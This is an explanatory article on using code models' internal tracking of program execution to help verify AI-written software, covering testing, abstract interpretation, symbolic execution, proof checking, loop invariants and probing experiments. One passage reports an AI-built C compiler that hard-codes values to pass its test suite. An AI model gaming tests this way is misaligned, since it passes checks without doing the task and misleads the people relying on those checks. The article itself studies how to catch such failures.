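# Can a code model's internal tracking of execution help verify AI-written software?

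## What verifying a program means, and what a model might simulate

Verifying a program means proving mathematically that it behaves correctly on every possible run. Testing, which is far more common, means running the program on some inputs and checking the results. Verification has existed for decades but has remained mostly specialist work, because the proofs are long and people had to write them by hand.

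Large language models, the systems behind today's coding assistants, have increased the amount of software that needs checking, and they may also help check it. A model trained on a lot of code appears to carry some information about what a program does when it runs, such as which values its variables take. Whether this helps verify the program depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model holds the information, that the model uses it, and that a verifier benefits from it.

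The question matters in practice because AI now writes so much code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that line counts overstate the gain in productivity. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that put AI's share of new code at 75% or more. The paper argues that the quantity alone could overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes code that experts can't follow.

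In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects code review. They followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests (proposed code changes) to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to about 21%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of the changes, so the study found no sign of a collapse in quality. However, developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and He and colleagues acknowledge that such measures miss defects.

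Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

One response is to have a second model review the code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is well worth having, but it would have missed the other two thirds. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes a widening gap between how fast AI agents write software and how well anyone can verify it, and proposes to close it with AI-assisted mathematical modelling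 and proof. The software researcher Martin Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

### A six-line program

These terms are easier to understand with an example program. This one takes a whole number n that is at least 0, and its variables can hold whole numbers of any size, as in Python.

```
1   i = 0
2   s = 0
3   while i < n:
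4       i = i + 1
5       s = s + 2
6   return s
```

A *specification* states precisely what a program must do, and people or tools check the program against it. Here the specification is that the result equals 2n.

A *program state* is a snapshot of a run at one moment, consisting of the values of all the program's variables and the point reached in the code. The *execution trace* is the sequence of program states in a run on one input. For n = 3, the trace has thirteen states.

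| Next line to run | i | s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not set | not set |
| 2 | 0 | not set |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |

(The value of n stays at 3 throughout.) The program returns 6, which is 2 × 3, so this run meets the specification.

The program is correct, but this run doesn't prove it. A program with the single line "return 6" would pass the same test. So would a version of the six lines written in C with ordinary 32-bit variables. For n = 3, that version produces exactly the trace above, but it fails at n = 1,073,741,824, where 2n is one more than the largest number such a variable can hold. More runs would help catch crude mistakes, but a tester can try only finitely many of the infinitely many values of n. Patrick Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*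 calls this the problem of absence of coverage, because testing examines only some of the possible executions and may miss the bad one.

This worry is more practical when an AI wrote the code, because a system that works towards passing tests can pass them in ways that have little to do with the task. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks. The compiler can compile the Linux operating system, but it also contains values hard-coded to satisfy the test suite, which is the same problem as "return 6" on a larger scale.

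### What "verified" commits anyone to

A verification result is only as good as its specification. The six-line program satisfies "the result is even", but so does a program that always returns 0. Even "the result equals 2n" leaves out things somebody might care about, such as efficiency. The program loops n times to do the work of one multiplication, and a verifier with that specification would still accept it. Kleppmann expects that as proofs become automatic, the hard part will be knowing whether the properties proved are the ones people wanted.

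*Soundness* means that whatever an analysis concludes about a program is true of every run it covers. A tool that explores only the first ten passes through a loop may be right about those ten, but it has established nothing about the eleventh. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that reports "possible error" for every program never wrongly clears one. Making a tool both sound and informative is difficult because, as Cousot explains, no algorithm can answer every non-trivial question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Any automatic tool must therefore sometimes raise false alarms, run forever or miss errors, and a sound tool can fail only in the first two ways.

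The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a verification result to hold. For the six-line program, it includes the analysis tool, the language's actual treatment of "+" and the computer's hardware. The operating-system kernel seL4 has one of the best-known correctness proofs in software. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware behaves as its model predicts, and that attached devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. It also assumes that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof software checked the proof correctly, although the kernel's developers think problems are much more likely to come from the code and hardware. They present the list as a strength because a skeptical reader can examine a few small pieces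 instead of many thousands of lines.

### Three ways to cover every run

*Abstract interpretation* runs a program on sets of values, so that one pass covers all inputs. The sets have to be simple enough for a computer to handle. An analysis might keep only the sign of each number, since a positive times a negative is always negative, or it might keep an interval between a lowest and a highest possible value. The analysis must cover every behaviour the program really has. If none of the behaviours it covers is an error of a given kind, the program is guaranteed to have no error of that kind. The analysis usually covers some impossible behaviours too. For example, if it keeps only signs, it has to allow a positive plus a negative to have any sign. If x lies between 0 and 1 and a program sets y to x and then z to x − y, an interval analysis gives z a range of −1 to 1, although z is always 0,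 because intervals don't record that x and y are equal. For the same reason, intervals can show that s in the six-line program never goes below 0, but not that it ends up equal to 2n. Abstract interpretation can therefore produce false alarms but not false negatives (Cousot, 2014). A richer kind of set that records relations between variables removes many false alarms but takes more computing time.

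*Symbolic execution* runs a program on unknowns instead of numbers and records the condition under which each path is taken. At an "if", the engine follows both branches, recording the condition for one and its opposite for the other. At the end of each path, it passes the recorded conditions to a solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of formulas. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) works through a small function with two inputs, a and b, each of which can take 2³² values. Random testing would be unlikely to find the inputs that make it fail. The symbolic engine finds one failing path, with the conditions a ≠ 0, b = 0 and 2(a + b) − 4 = 0, and the solver returns a = 2, b = 0.

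If the engine explores every path and the solver can settle every condition, this method finds all the failing inputs and raises no false alarms. Real programs rarely meet these conditions. In the six-line program, every value of n from 0 upwards creates a separate path, so the engine confirms one result after another and never finishes. *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution* (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025) lists such loops among the method's persistent weaknesses, along with calls to outside code and data structures linked together in memory. KLEE, a widely used engine, stops loops after a set number of passes, so it can no longer guarantee finding every failing input. The method is still good at finding bugs. Baldoni and colleagues report that symbolic tools at Microsoft accounted for nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing (feeding a program malformed files) turned up during the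 development of Windows 7.

A tool can reason about all the passes of a loop together, without unrolling it, if it has a suitable *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. In the six-line program, "s equals 2i" is an invariant, as the rows of the trace where line 3 comes next suggest. It is briefly false between lines 4 and 5, but an invariant doesn't have to hold in the middle of a pass. Finding a suitable invariant is hard in general, and for many real loops no automatic method succeeds.

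In *proof checking*, a person or machine writes a formal proof that the program meets its specification. A *proof checker*, itself a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. The proof can cover all inputs and almost any property that its author can state. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) explains that the checker's size matters because someone who completely distrusts a proof can write their own checker and run the proof through it, wherever the proof came from. Kleppmann concludes that it does little harm if language models invent nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

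The hard part is finding the proof. Kleppmann reports that seL4, as of 2009, had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. The manual for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, describes a stricter procedure for high-risk situations, including proofs from an "unaligned AI". People write the theorem statement and keep it in a trusted file. A separate tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, rechecks it, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. According to the manual, this procedure is meaningful only if the statement in the trusted file is right.

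### Looking inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. A layer's vector for one token is called a *hidden state*. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for each possible next token, and training adjusts the model until those probabilities fit the training text. Nobody assigns meanings to the thousand or more numbers in a hidden state, so a person learns nothing from reading them directly.

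A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's hidden states. To test whether a model tracks the variable i, researchers give it many programs, save its hidden states at a certain point in each, and run the programs to get the true value of i at that point. They then train the probe to predict that value from the hidden states. If the probe predicts i correctly on programs it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain information about i.

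Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, did this with a model they had trained on short programs for steering a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program, but never in between. A probe could still recover facts about the intermediate states, such as the robot's position and direction, and it became more accurate over the later part of the model's training. This does not fully establish that the model, rather than the probe, tracks the robot, because a probe is itself trained and a capable one might work out the robot's position from a mere record of the instructions. Jin and Rinard designed a control experiment to test for this possibility.

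Their robot programs had no loops or branches, so each instruction corresponded to one program state. In the six-line program, line 5 appears once in the text, but the run for n = 3 reaches it three times, with a different value of s each time. A hidden state at line 5 therefore has no single "current value" of s to represent. It might represent the final value, the fact that s grows twice as fast as i, or neither. A researcher has to decide what to look for before training the probe.

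### Three things called simulation

People mean different things when they say that a language model "simulates" a program. *Internal tracking* means that the model's hidden states contain information about program state, whether or not the model uses it. Detecting this information takes a probe or a similar instrument. A *written trace* is an execution trace that the model produces as text. Given the program and n = 3, the model writes i = 0, s = 0, then i = 1, s = 2, and so on to the end. *Execution prediction* means stating what a program will output or do without running it. A model can attempt this with or without a written trace; without one, a bare prediction of the output is just the answer, 6.

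A correct bare prediction does not require the other two. A model that recognises the loop as a slow way of doubling can calculate 2 × 3 and skip every intermediate state. It could do the same for n = 1,000,000, where a full written trace would contain 3,000,004 program states. The model's training data might also have included a near-identical program with its answer.

Written traces are weaker evidence about a model's internal computation than they look. Once the text contains "i = 2, s = 4", the model can read those values from its own output and needs only one comparison and two additions to produce the next entry. So a model might write a perfect trace for n = 3 and still get the answer wrong when it has to respond immediately, because any computation the answer needs must then happen within its layers. A trace can also contain an error halfway through, such as s = 5, and still end with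 the correct value, 6, because the model got the last line by doubling 3 without using the earlier lines.

It is just as conceivable that a model tracks the execution but gives a wrong answer. A probe might read i = 3 and s = 6 from the hidden states while the computation that picks the next token uses other information, and the model answers 8, the result of one pass too many. The probe's success would show that the correct values were available, but not that they affected what the model wrote.

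All of this concerns a single input, and a computer can run the six lines on n = 3 instantly and without error. A model that reproduces the run perfectly therefore gives a verifier only one more test result, and a less trustworthy one than an actual run would give. To be useful, the model has to supply something that a run does not. A relation such as "s equals 2i" would qualify, since it holds at every loop test of every run and no single program state contains it. An informed guess about code that formal tools cannot handle might also qualify. Li and colleagues point out that language models can reason directly about unbounded loops and external libraries, where symbolic engines get stuck. They also call the models approximate oracles, which sometimes give the wrong answer, so a model's answer alone cannot establish that a program is correct.

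## How an unreliable guess can help a reliable proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of a very large number can take months of computing, but anyone with a computer can confirm them by multiplying. Proofs about programs are similar, so a language model that is often wrong can still help, as long as everything it proposes goes through a sound checker.

The idea is older than language models. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the recipient runs a small checker instead of trusting the supplier. *Lemur* (Wu and Barrett, 2023) uses a language model in the supplier's role. The model proposes invariants, automated reasoning tools check them, and a mathematical proof shows that the combined procedure is sound.

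### Three checks for infinitely many runs

The trace of the six-line program for n = 3 suggests the invariant "s = 2i" and also shows that i never rises above n. A model might therefore guess the combined invariant "s = 2i and i ≤ n". A rule that Tony Hoare published in 1969 reduces the proof for all inputs to three checks.

1. **The invariant holds at the start.** After lines 1 and 2, i and s are both 0, so s = 2i. Since n is at least 0, i ≤ n.
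2. **Each pass preserves it.** Suppose it holds at line 3 and the loop continues, so i < n. Line 4 raises i to i + 1. Line 5 raises s to s + 2, which is 2i + 2, or twice the new i. Because i and n are whole numbers, i < n means that i + 1 ≤ n.
3. **At exit, it gives the result.** The loop stops only when i ≥ n. The invariant says i ≤ n, so i = n and s = 2n.

The three checks are finite, as *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) points out, yet they cover every n. Hoare's rule establishes only what is true if the loop ends. This loop does end, because n − i falls by 1 on each pass and the loop stops when n − i reaches 0.

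A guess can be true and still be too weak to complete the proof. "s = 2i" passes the first two checks, but at exit it doesn't rule out i = 5 and s = 10 when n = 3. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program in which x must never end up as 700. Knowing that x is positive isn't enough to prove this, but knowing that x always leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 is, because 700 leaves remainder 0.

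A guess can also be false even though it fits the trace. For example, "s ≤ 6" is true throughout the run for n = 3, but the second check rejects it, because with n = 10 a pass that starts at s = 6 ends at s = 8. Daikon, a well-known tool, produces such guesses by running a program and reporting whatever was true every time. Wei and colleagues criticise an earlier study for grading language models against Daikon's output, which may be wrong.

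The checks also reveal a difference between the Python program and the 32-bit C version that the run for n = 3 could not. A checker that models 32-bit arithmetic rejects the same guess for the C version at the second check, because s eventually overflows.

Quokka, a system by Wei and colleagues, uses a verifier to check whether each guess is true in every run and whether the property people care about holds if the guess is assumed. If both checks succeed, they prove the property. If the property fails even under the assumption, the program has a real fault, whether or not the guess was true, because an assumption can only remove runs from consideration. Any other outcome is inconclusive. Wei and colleagues prove that a conclusive result is always correct if the verifier is sound, so a bad guess can waste two queries but can't cause a wrong result.

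### What a wrong guess costs

Proposing invariants is one of four ways a verifier might use a model's knowledge of execution, and the others carry different risks.

| What the model does | What a wrong guess costs |
|---|---|
| Proposes invariants or lemmas (intermediate steps of a proof) | Time |
| Chooses what to check first | Time, and coverage if the budget runs out |
| Supplies the behaviour of missing code | Soundness, if the verifier takes the guess as fact |
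| Replaces the checker | Soundness |

Suppose a team has 10,000 functions, can verify only 500, and uses a model's ranking to choose them. If the ranking is poor, the 500 proofs are still valid, but the faulty functions may be among the 9,500 that nobody checked, so the team shouldn't assume those are safe. Researchers have begun to test probes for this kind of ranking.

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model choose what to investigate, but a fixed program, the harness, grades how much each piece of evidence counts. Evidence that cites an existing line of code is graded "cited", which doesn't show that the line supports the claim. Only a failure that the harness reproduces itself is graded "witnessed". At 475 places where a program might use a pointer that points to nothing, the harness reproduced 293 failures, against 253 for a comparable agent without these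 rules. Those 293 failures are real, but the other 182 cases are still undecided, because failing to reproduce a fault doesn't show that there isn't one.

Guessing is more dangerous when code is missing. Suppose line 5 of the example read "s = bump(s)" and the source of bump were unavailable. A model might guess that bump adds 2. The three checks would then pass, but they would prove only that the result is 2n *if* bump adds 2. If bump returned 0 whenever s was 100, the program would fail for every n above 50. The checker couldn't detect this without bump's code, so the guess would become part of the trusted base. A verifier could instead assume that bump might return anything, which is sound but makes the result impossible to prove.

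When a model replaces the checker, nothing catches the model's errors before the verdict. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked models whether a proposed code change would give the same test results as a reference solution, without running either. The models had to fill in a template with premises, a trace for each test and a conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 93% of 200 cases, compared with 87% when it explored the code without the template. Ugare and Chandra describe the template as a certificate that stops the model from skipping cases. But in their error analysis, they found that the model sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, or guessed a library's behaviour from its names. Nothing checked the individual steps, so a completed template could still be wrong. A 7% error rate may be acceptable for training feedback, one of the uses they propose,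 but it is far too high for a verifier. The task was also easier than verification, since it concerned only the results of particular tests.

### Why not just run the code?

If a model predicts that a certain input causes a crash, the sensible way to check is to run the code on that input. This works for any claim that *some* input causes a failure, so the model only needs to suggest the input.

Running a program is not enough to prove a claim about *all* inputs. *CWM* (2025), which introduces a code world model (a language model trained to predict program state after each executed line), gives termination as an example. Waiting for a program to finish cannot show that it loops forever, and trying inputs one at a time cannot show that it stops on all of them. A model can help with either problem only by supplying something general, such as an invariant.

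Simulation may also be useful when code cannot run because part of it is missing or the right hardware isn't available, or when running it would take a lot of resources. The models in Ugare and Chandra's experiments worked without the software that each project depends on, and not having to install it was part of the appeal. A fair comparison in such cases would include the resources needed to make the code runnable.

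Errors also compound in long simulations. For n = 32, the trace of the six-line program has 100 program states. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each state right and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect trace is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 states, it is about 0.004%. For n = 1,000,000, a model could make no more than about one error per 4.3 million states to have even a 50% chance of a perfect trace.

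Real errors aren't independent, because some operations are harder than others and one mistake can make everything after it wrong. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that long traces failed mainly because the model wrote the wrong next command. When given the correct commands, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps.

Checking each step can let an unreliable model complete a long proof. Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas and a model proves each one correctly half the time. Without a checker, the chance that all 100 proofs are correct is less than one in 10³⁰. With a checker that rejects each bad attempt immediately, the model needs about 200 attempts on average to prove them all. This assumes that the lemmas are the right ones and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the model keeps repeating the same mistake, it will never finish, but the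 checker will still reject its false proofs.

### What no model can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, then loops forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "loops". The algorithm would be wrong about this program, so it can't exist.

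Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, including memory safety and whether two programs are equivalent (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*). Finding loop invariants is also undecidable in general. A language model running on a computer is an algorithm, so no amount of training can exempt it from these limits.

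Guesses can still be useful despite these theorems. The theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but any particular program may still be easy to verify. They also don't affect proof checking, since a computer can always determine whether a given formal proof follows the rules.

Sultan and colleagues tested models' guesses about 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. They sampled ten answers per program and counted a verdict only if all ten agreed. Scored this way, GPT-5, a model from 2025, would have placed second among the competition's specialised tools. In the competition, a tool that says a program can run forever must also describe an infinite path, which separate software checks. GPT-5 gave a valid description with only 41% of its correct answers of this kind. A verifier could not have used the rest, even though they were correct.

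### How much a model can track

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so before a model writes its first token, it performs the same number of consecutive operations on a ten-line program as on a ten-thousand-line one. But following a program can require many consecutive operations.

Theorists describe this limit using TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input's length. Each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, under standard assumptions about its numerical precision.

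Tracking swapped variables appears to lie beyond that limit. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) considers code that repeatedly swaps entries in a list of five. Working out where each value ends up is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no single transformer can answer immediately and correctly for swap sequences of every length, and adding layers would only extend the length it can handle.

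Other kinds of assignment are easier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks four:

| Kind of assignment | Example | What determines the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | The only assignment |
| Set again | x = 4, later x = 2 | The latest assignment |
| Update from itself | x = x + 5 | All updates since x was last set |
| Swap | x, y = y, x | All the swaps, in order |

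Lines 4 and 5 of the six-line program are updates of the third kind. Whether a transformer can track them without writing anything down depends on how theorists idealise the transformer. One standard idealisation can handle everything in the table except unrestricted swaps, again assuming NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. Another, which theorists think better reflects what transformers learn to do on inputs longer than their training examples, can't even handle every problem of the "set again" kind.

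The harder kinds matter in practice. The same study took short Python functions from a standard benchmark and counted the steps at which changing a variable could change the final output. Many functions had very few such steps, but many others had a great many, as the harder kinds typically do. Current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, did no better than chance on updates and swaps once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

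The theorems cover inputs of every length, so a model could still be reliable on programs of ordinary size. They also concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting.

Writing intermediate steps removes much of the restriction, because the model can read its own output and continue from there. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise how the model's power grows with the number of written steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model stays within TC⁰. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track any system with finitely many states, including the swaps, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed. If it grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If there is no limit on the number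 of steps, the model can carry out any computation, although the halting problem remains undecidable. In the proofs, the steps work much like a written trace, and the model finds what a memory cell contains by looking back to the last step that wrote to it.

No fixed budget of written steps is enough for everything. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, write CoT(r(n)) for the problems that transformers can solve with about r(n) written steps on inputs of length n. They prove that for any reasonable r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0,

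CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

In words, even a slightly larger power of the budget makes new problems solvable.

Their work also uses an earlier result, which shows that a conventional machine can reproduce a transformer's r written steps in roughly r² + n² steps of its own. If a problem takes a conventional machine at least T steps, and T is much larger than n², a transformer therefore needs at least about √T written steps. So a model can replace a very long run with a few lines of reasoning only when the particular program has a shortcut, as the six-line program does.

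### When part of the code is missing

Models often see only one function or a few files of a large program, so they have to make assumptions about the rest. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes *completion semantics*, a definition of correctness for this situation.

They begin with a short C function that receives a data structure s, saves the location of a list called a, fills s with zeros and returns the first item of the list. Whether it always returns 0 depends on the definition of s, which isn't in the fragment. If the list is stored inside s, the zeros overwrite it and the function always returns 0. If s holds only a pointer to a list stored elsewhere, the list survives and the function may return something else.

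A *completion* is the fragment plus enough code to make a whole program. A *completion model* is the set of completions that count as admissible (it is not a language model). A bug report is correct if the bug occurs in at least one admissible completion, while a safety claim is correct if every admissible completion is safe. In the earlier example, "the result is 2n" is true of every completion in which bump adds 2, but not of every completion that compiles.

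The answer can depend on which completions are chosen for the missing code. One AI-generated report said that cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, could write past the end of a 40-byte buffer. The code checks the length of the text before copying it, but it could still overflow the buffer if the missing function that produces the text were allowed to give a false length. The real function gives the correct length, and cURL's developers rejected the report.

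This account separates three errors that people often group together as "hallucination". A model may make wrong assumptions about missing code, reason badly from reasonable assumptions, or be right about a bug but fail to construct an example that demonstrates it.

Liu and colleagues built a tool that asks a language model to write the missing code and an input that triggers the reported bug. Other software then compiles and runs the result. The tool produced working demonstrations for 43 of 50 known vulnerabilities. For 12 false reports about cURL, it found no demonstration in eight cases and an unrealistic one in four. But when the researchers allowed any code that compiled, it produced supposed demonstrations for ten of the 12. A crash is therefore weak evidence of a real vulnerability unless the added code is plausible, and in normal use the tool relies on the language model to judge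 plausibility. The tool no longer produced the four unrealistic demonstrations once the researchers gave it facts about the real program, such as that callers always leave enough room in a certain buffer. But they chose those facts knowing that the reports were false.

The method can refute a claim of safety by finding one admissible completion that fails, but finding none doesn't prove safety. A proof has to cover every admissible completion, so somebody must state what the missing code is allowed to do. Verification tools have long used such statements, called contracts. With the contract "bump returns its argument plus 2", the proof that the program returns 2n is valid for every version of bump that satisfies the contract, and anyone who has the source of bump can check separately whether it does.

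## Probing experiments that look for program state inside models

Most of the evidence that language models hold information about execution comes from probes. Jin and Rinard began this line of work with a study of robot programs, first released in 2023. They tested the view that a model trained only to predict the next token of code learns which tokens tend to follow which, and nothing about what the programs do.

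### Robot programs without loops

The programs were in Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s in which a robot moves around a grid. The grids had 8 by 8 squares, some with obstacles, and the programs used five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each one on five random grids. Each training example consisted of the five grids before and after the run, followed by the program. They trained a model with 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on only these examples.

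In testing, the model received new sets of grids and had to write a program to turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs worked on all five grids.

While the model wrote each program, the researchers saved its hidden states, averaged over the layers, and ran the commands to get the true program states. They then trained probes on the hidden states to predict three facts about each program state: the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle stood directly ahead. They report the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

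A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, scored 63.2%. Probes with one and two hidden layers, which can learn more complicated rules, scored 79.1% and 82.3%.

These figures are hard to judge without knowing how well guessing would do. Whether an obstacle is ahead is a yes-or-no question, and four of the five commands leave the robot on the same square, so guessing that it hasn't moved is often correct after one command. The two-hidden-layer probe's accuracy on position fell from 93.3% after one command to 62.9% after eight. Jin and Rinard consider this drop consistent with execution, since errors build up from step to step.

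Recall from training can't fully explain the scores. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training text never included the result of running only one to five, yet the probes also did well at those lengths. Some recall probably does occur, since the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumps from 51.5% after five commands to 59.9% after six, the shortest length for which the model had seen results.

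Jin and Rinard call what the probes recover an abstract interpretation of the program. The full program state includes every marker and obstacle on the grid, but the probes' targets include only three facts about it, much as a sign analysis keeps only the sign of each number. Tracking those three facts from command to command is, formally, an abstract interpretation.

This is still quite different from what a verifier does, because the probes followed runs on particular grids, not all inputs at once. A sound analysis that kept only these three facts would lose the map, so after most moves it would have to allow both answers about the square ahead. A probe always gives a definite answer, which is sometimes false.

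The probes could also predict states the robot hadn't reached yet. With two hidden layers, they scored 79.2% for one command further ahead and 77.3% for two. Assuming that the state won't change scores 83.9% and 75.6%, so the probes did worse than this rule at one command and only slightly better at two. The comparison is a little unfair to the probes, because the rule starts from the exact current state, while the probes have to recover everything from hidden states. Even so, this is weak evidence that the model represents its program in advance, especially as the prompt contained the "after" grids, which show where the robot has to end up.

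Another of their experiments is closer to a verifier's situation, where the program already exists. They blanked out the "after" grids and fed the model a fixed program instead of letting it write one. The two-hidden-layer probe still scored 82.5% on the state after the latest command the model had processed.

### Changing what the commands mean

A probe with more *capacity*, the ability to learn complicated rules, is more likely to work out the robot's position itself from just a list of commands. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a general check called a *control task*, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does just as well on those, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

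Random labels couldn't show whether the hidden states for the robot programs held more than a list of commands. Such labels have no connection with the commands, so even a probe with a perfect list would fail to predict them. Jin and Rinard therefore kept the programs and the hidden states but changed the rules of the language. One version swapped left and right. The other gave all five commands new meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They re-ran every program under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, the new rules should have been about as easy to learn as the real ones.

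| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Scores fell by about 2 to 6 points after the swap and by 6 to 12 points after the full reassignment. These drops support the view that the hidden states contained more than a list. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the two-hidden-layer probe reached 76.1% for a language the model had never encountered, either by working out the states from the commands or by converting the real states into the new ones. So the 82.3% can't mean that the model itself tracks 82% of the states. In the experiment with fixed programs, swapping left and right barely changed this probe's score (82.4% against 82.5%), although reassigning all five commands lowered it by 4.8 points.

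Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, found two faults in their own control. In the real language, the commands to put down or pick up a marker don't affect the robot's position or direction, but under the reassigned rules both commands turn the robot. This made the invented language harder to trace, which could lower the scores regardless of what the model had learned. The second fault was that the prompt contained the "after" grids, which carry information about what the real commands do.

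They repeated the experiment with random programs and a copy of the "before" grid in place of the "after" grid. This time they exchanged meanings only among the three commands that move or turn the robot. They also proved when such a comparison is valid. Write acc(A, B) for a probe's accuracy when the model learned from programs with meanings A and the probe has to predict states under meanings B. The quantity of interest is how much the model's training on the real language contributes:

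acc(real, real) − acc(other, real).

Measuring this directly would require training a second model on the other language. The difference acc(real, real) − acc(real, other) requires only a second probe, and it is a lower bound on the quantity of interest if acc(real, other) ≥ acc(other, real). Jin and Rinard assume this condition holds because the two languages differ only in which command has which meaning.

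The difference was positive for every probe. For program lengths whose results had appeared in training, the probes with one and two hidden layers scored about 12 and 15 points higher on the real meanings. For lengths whose results the model had never seen, they scored only about 4 and 7 points higher. Raw accuracy was lower for the familiar lengths (about 48% and 51%) than for the unfamiliar ones (52% and 58%), so judging by raw accuracy alone would give the wrong idea of where the model contributed more.

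When the researchers swapped only left and right, the difference was noise around zero, which they attribute to the new path usually being a mirror image of the old one. They argue that one positive result from a valid comparison is enough. It is enough to show that the model holds some information about program state, but not how much.

None of these programs had loops or branches, so the model had one token, and a full pass through its layers, for each new program state. The robot results therefore don't show whether a model can follow s through the loop in the six-line program. Verifiers also need the least help with code without loops or branches, because a symbolic engine can follow its single path to the end.

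### Variables and types

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a similar search using programs that assign values to variables. Each of the 26 possible variables held a digit or nothing. The model did its task well, so the researchers expected to find the whole program state in its hidden states after each line. Linear probes mostly failed to find it. At the best layer, the probes gave the right value for 30.87% of the assigned variables and the right complete state 8.90% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model tracks only the variables it needs. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be spread over several tokens or take a form that a linear probe can't extract.

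In ordinary Python, a variable's final value is often already visible in the prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found that probes for variables' final values did not clearly beat guessing among the values visible in the prompt.

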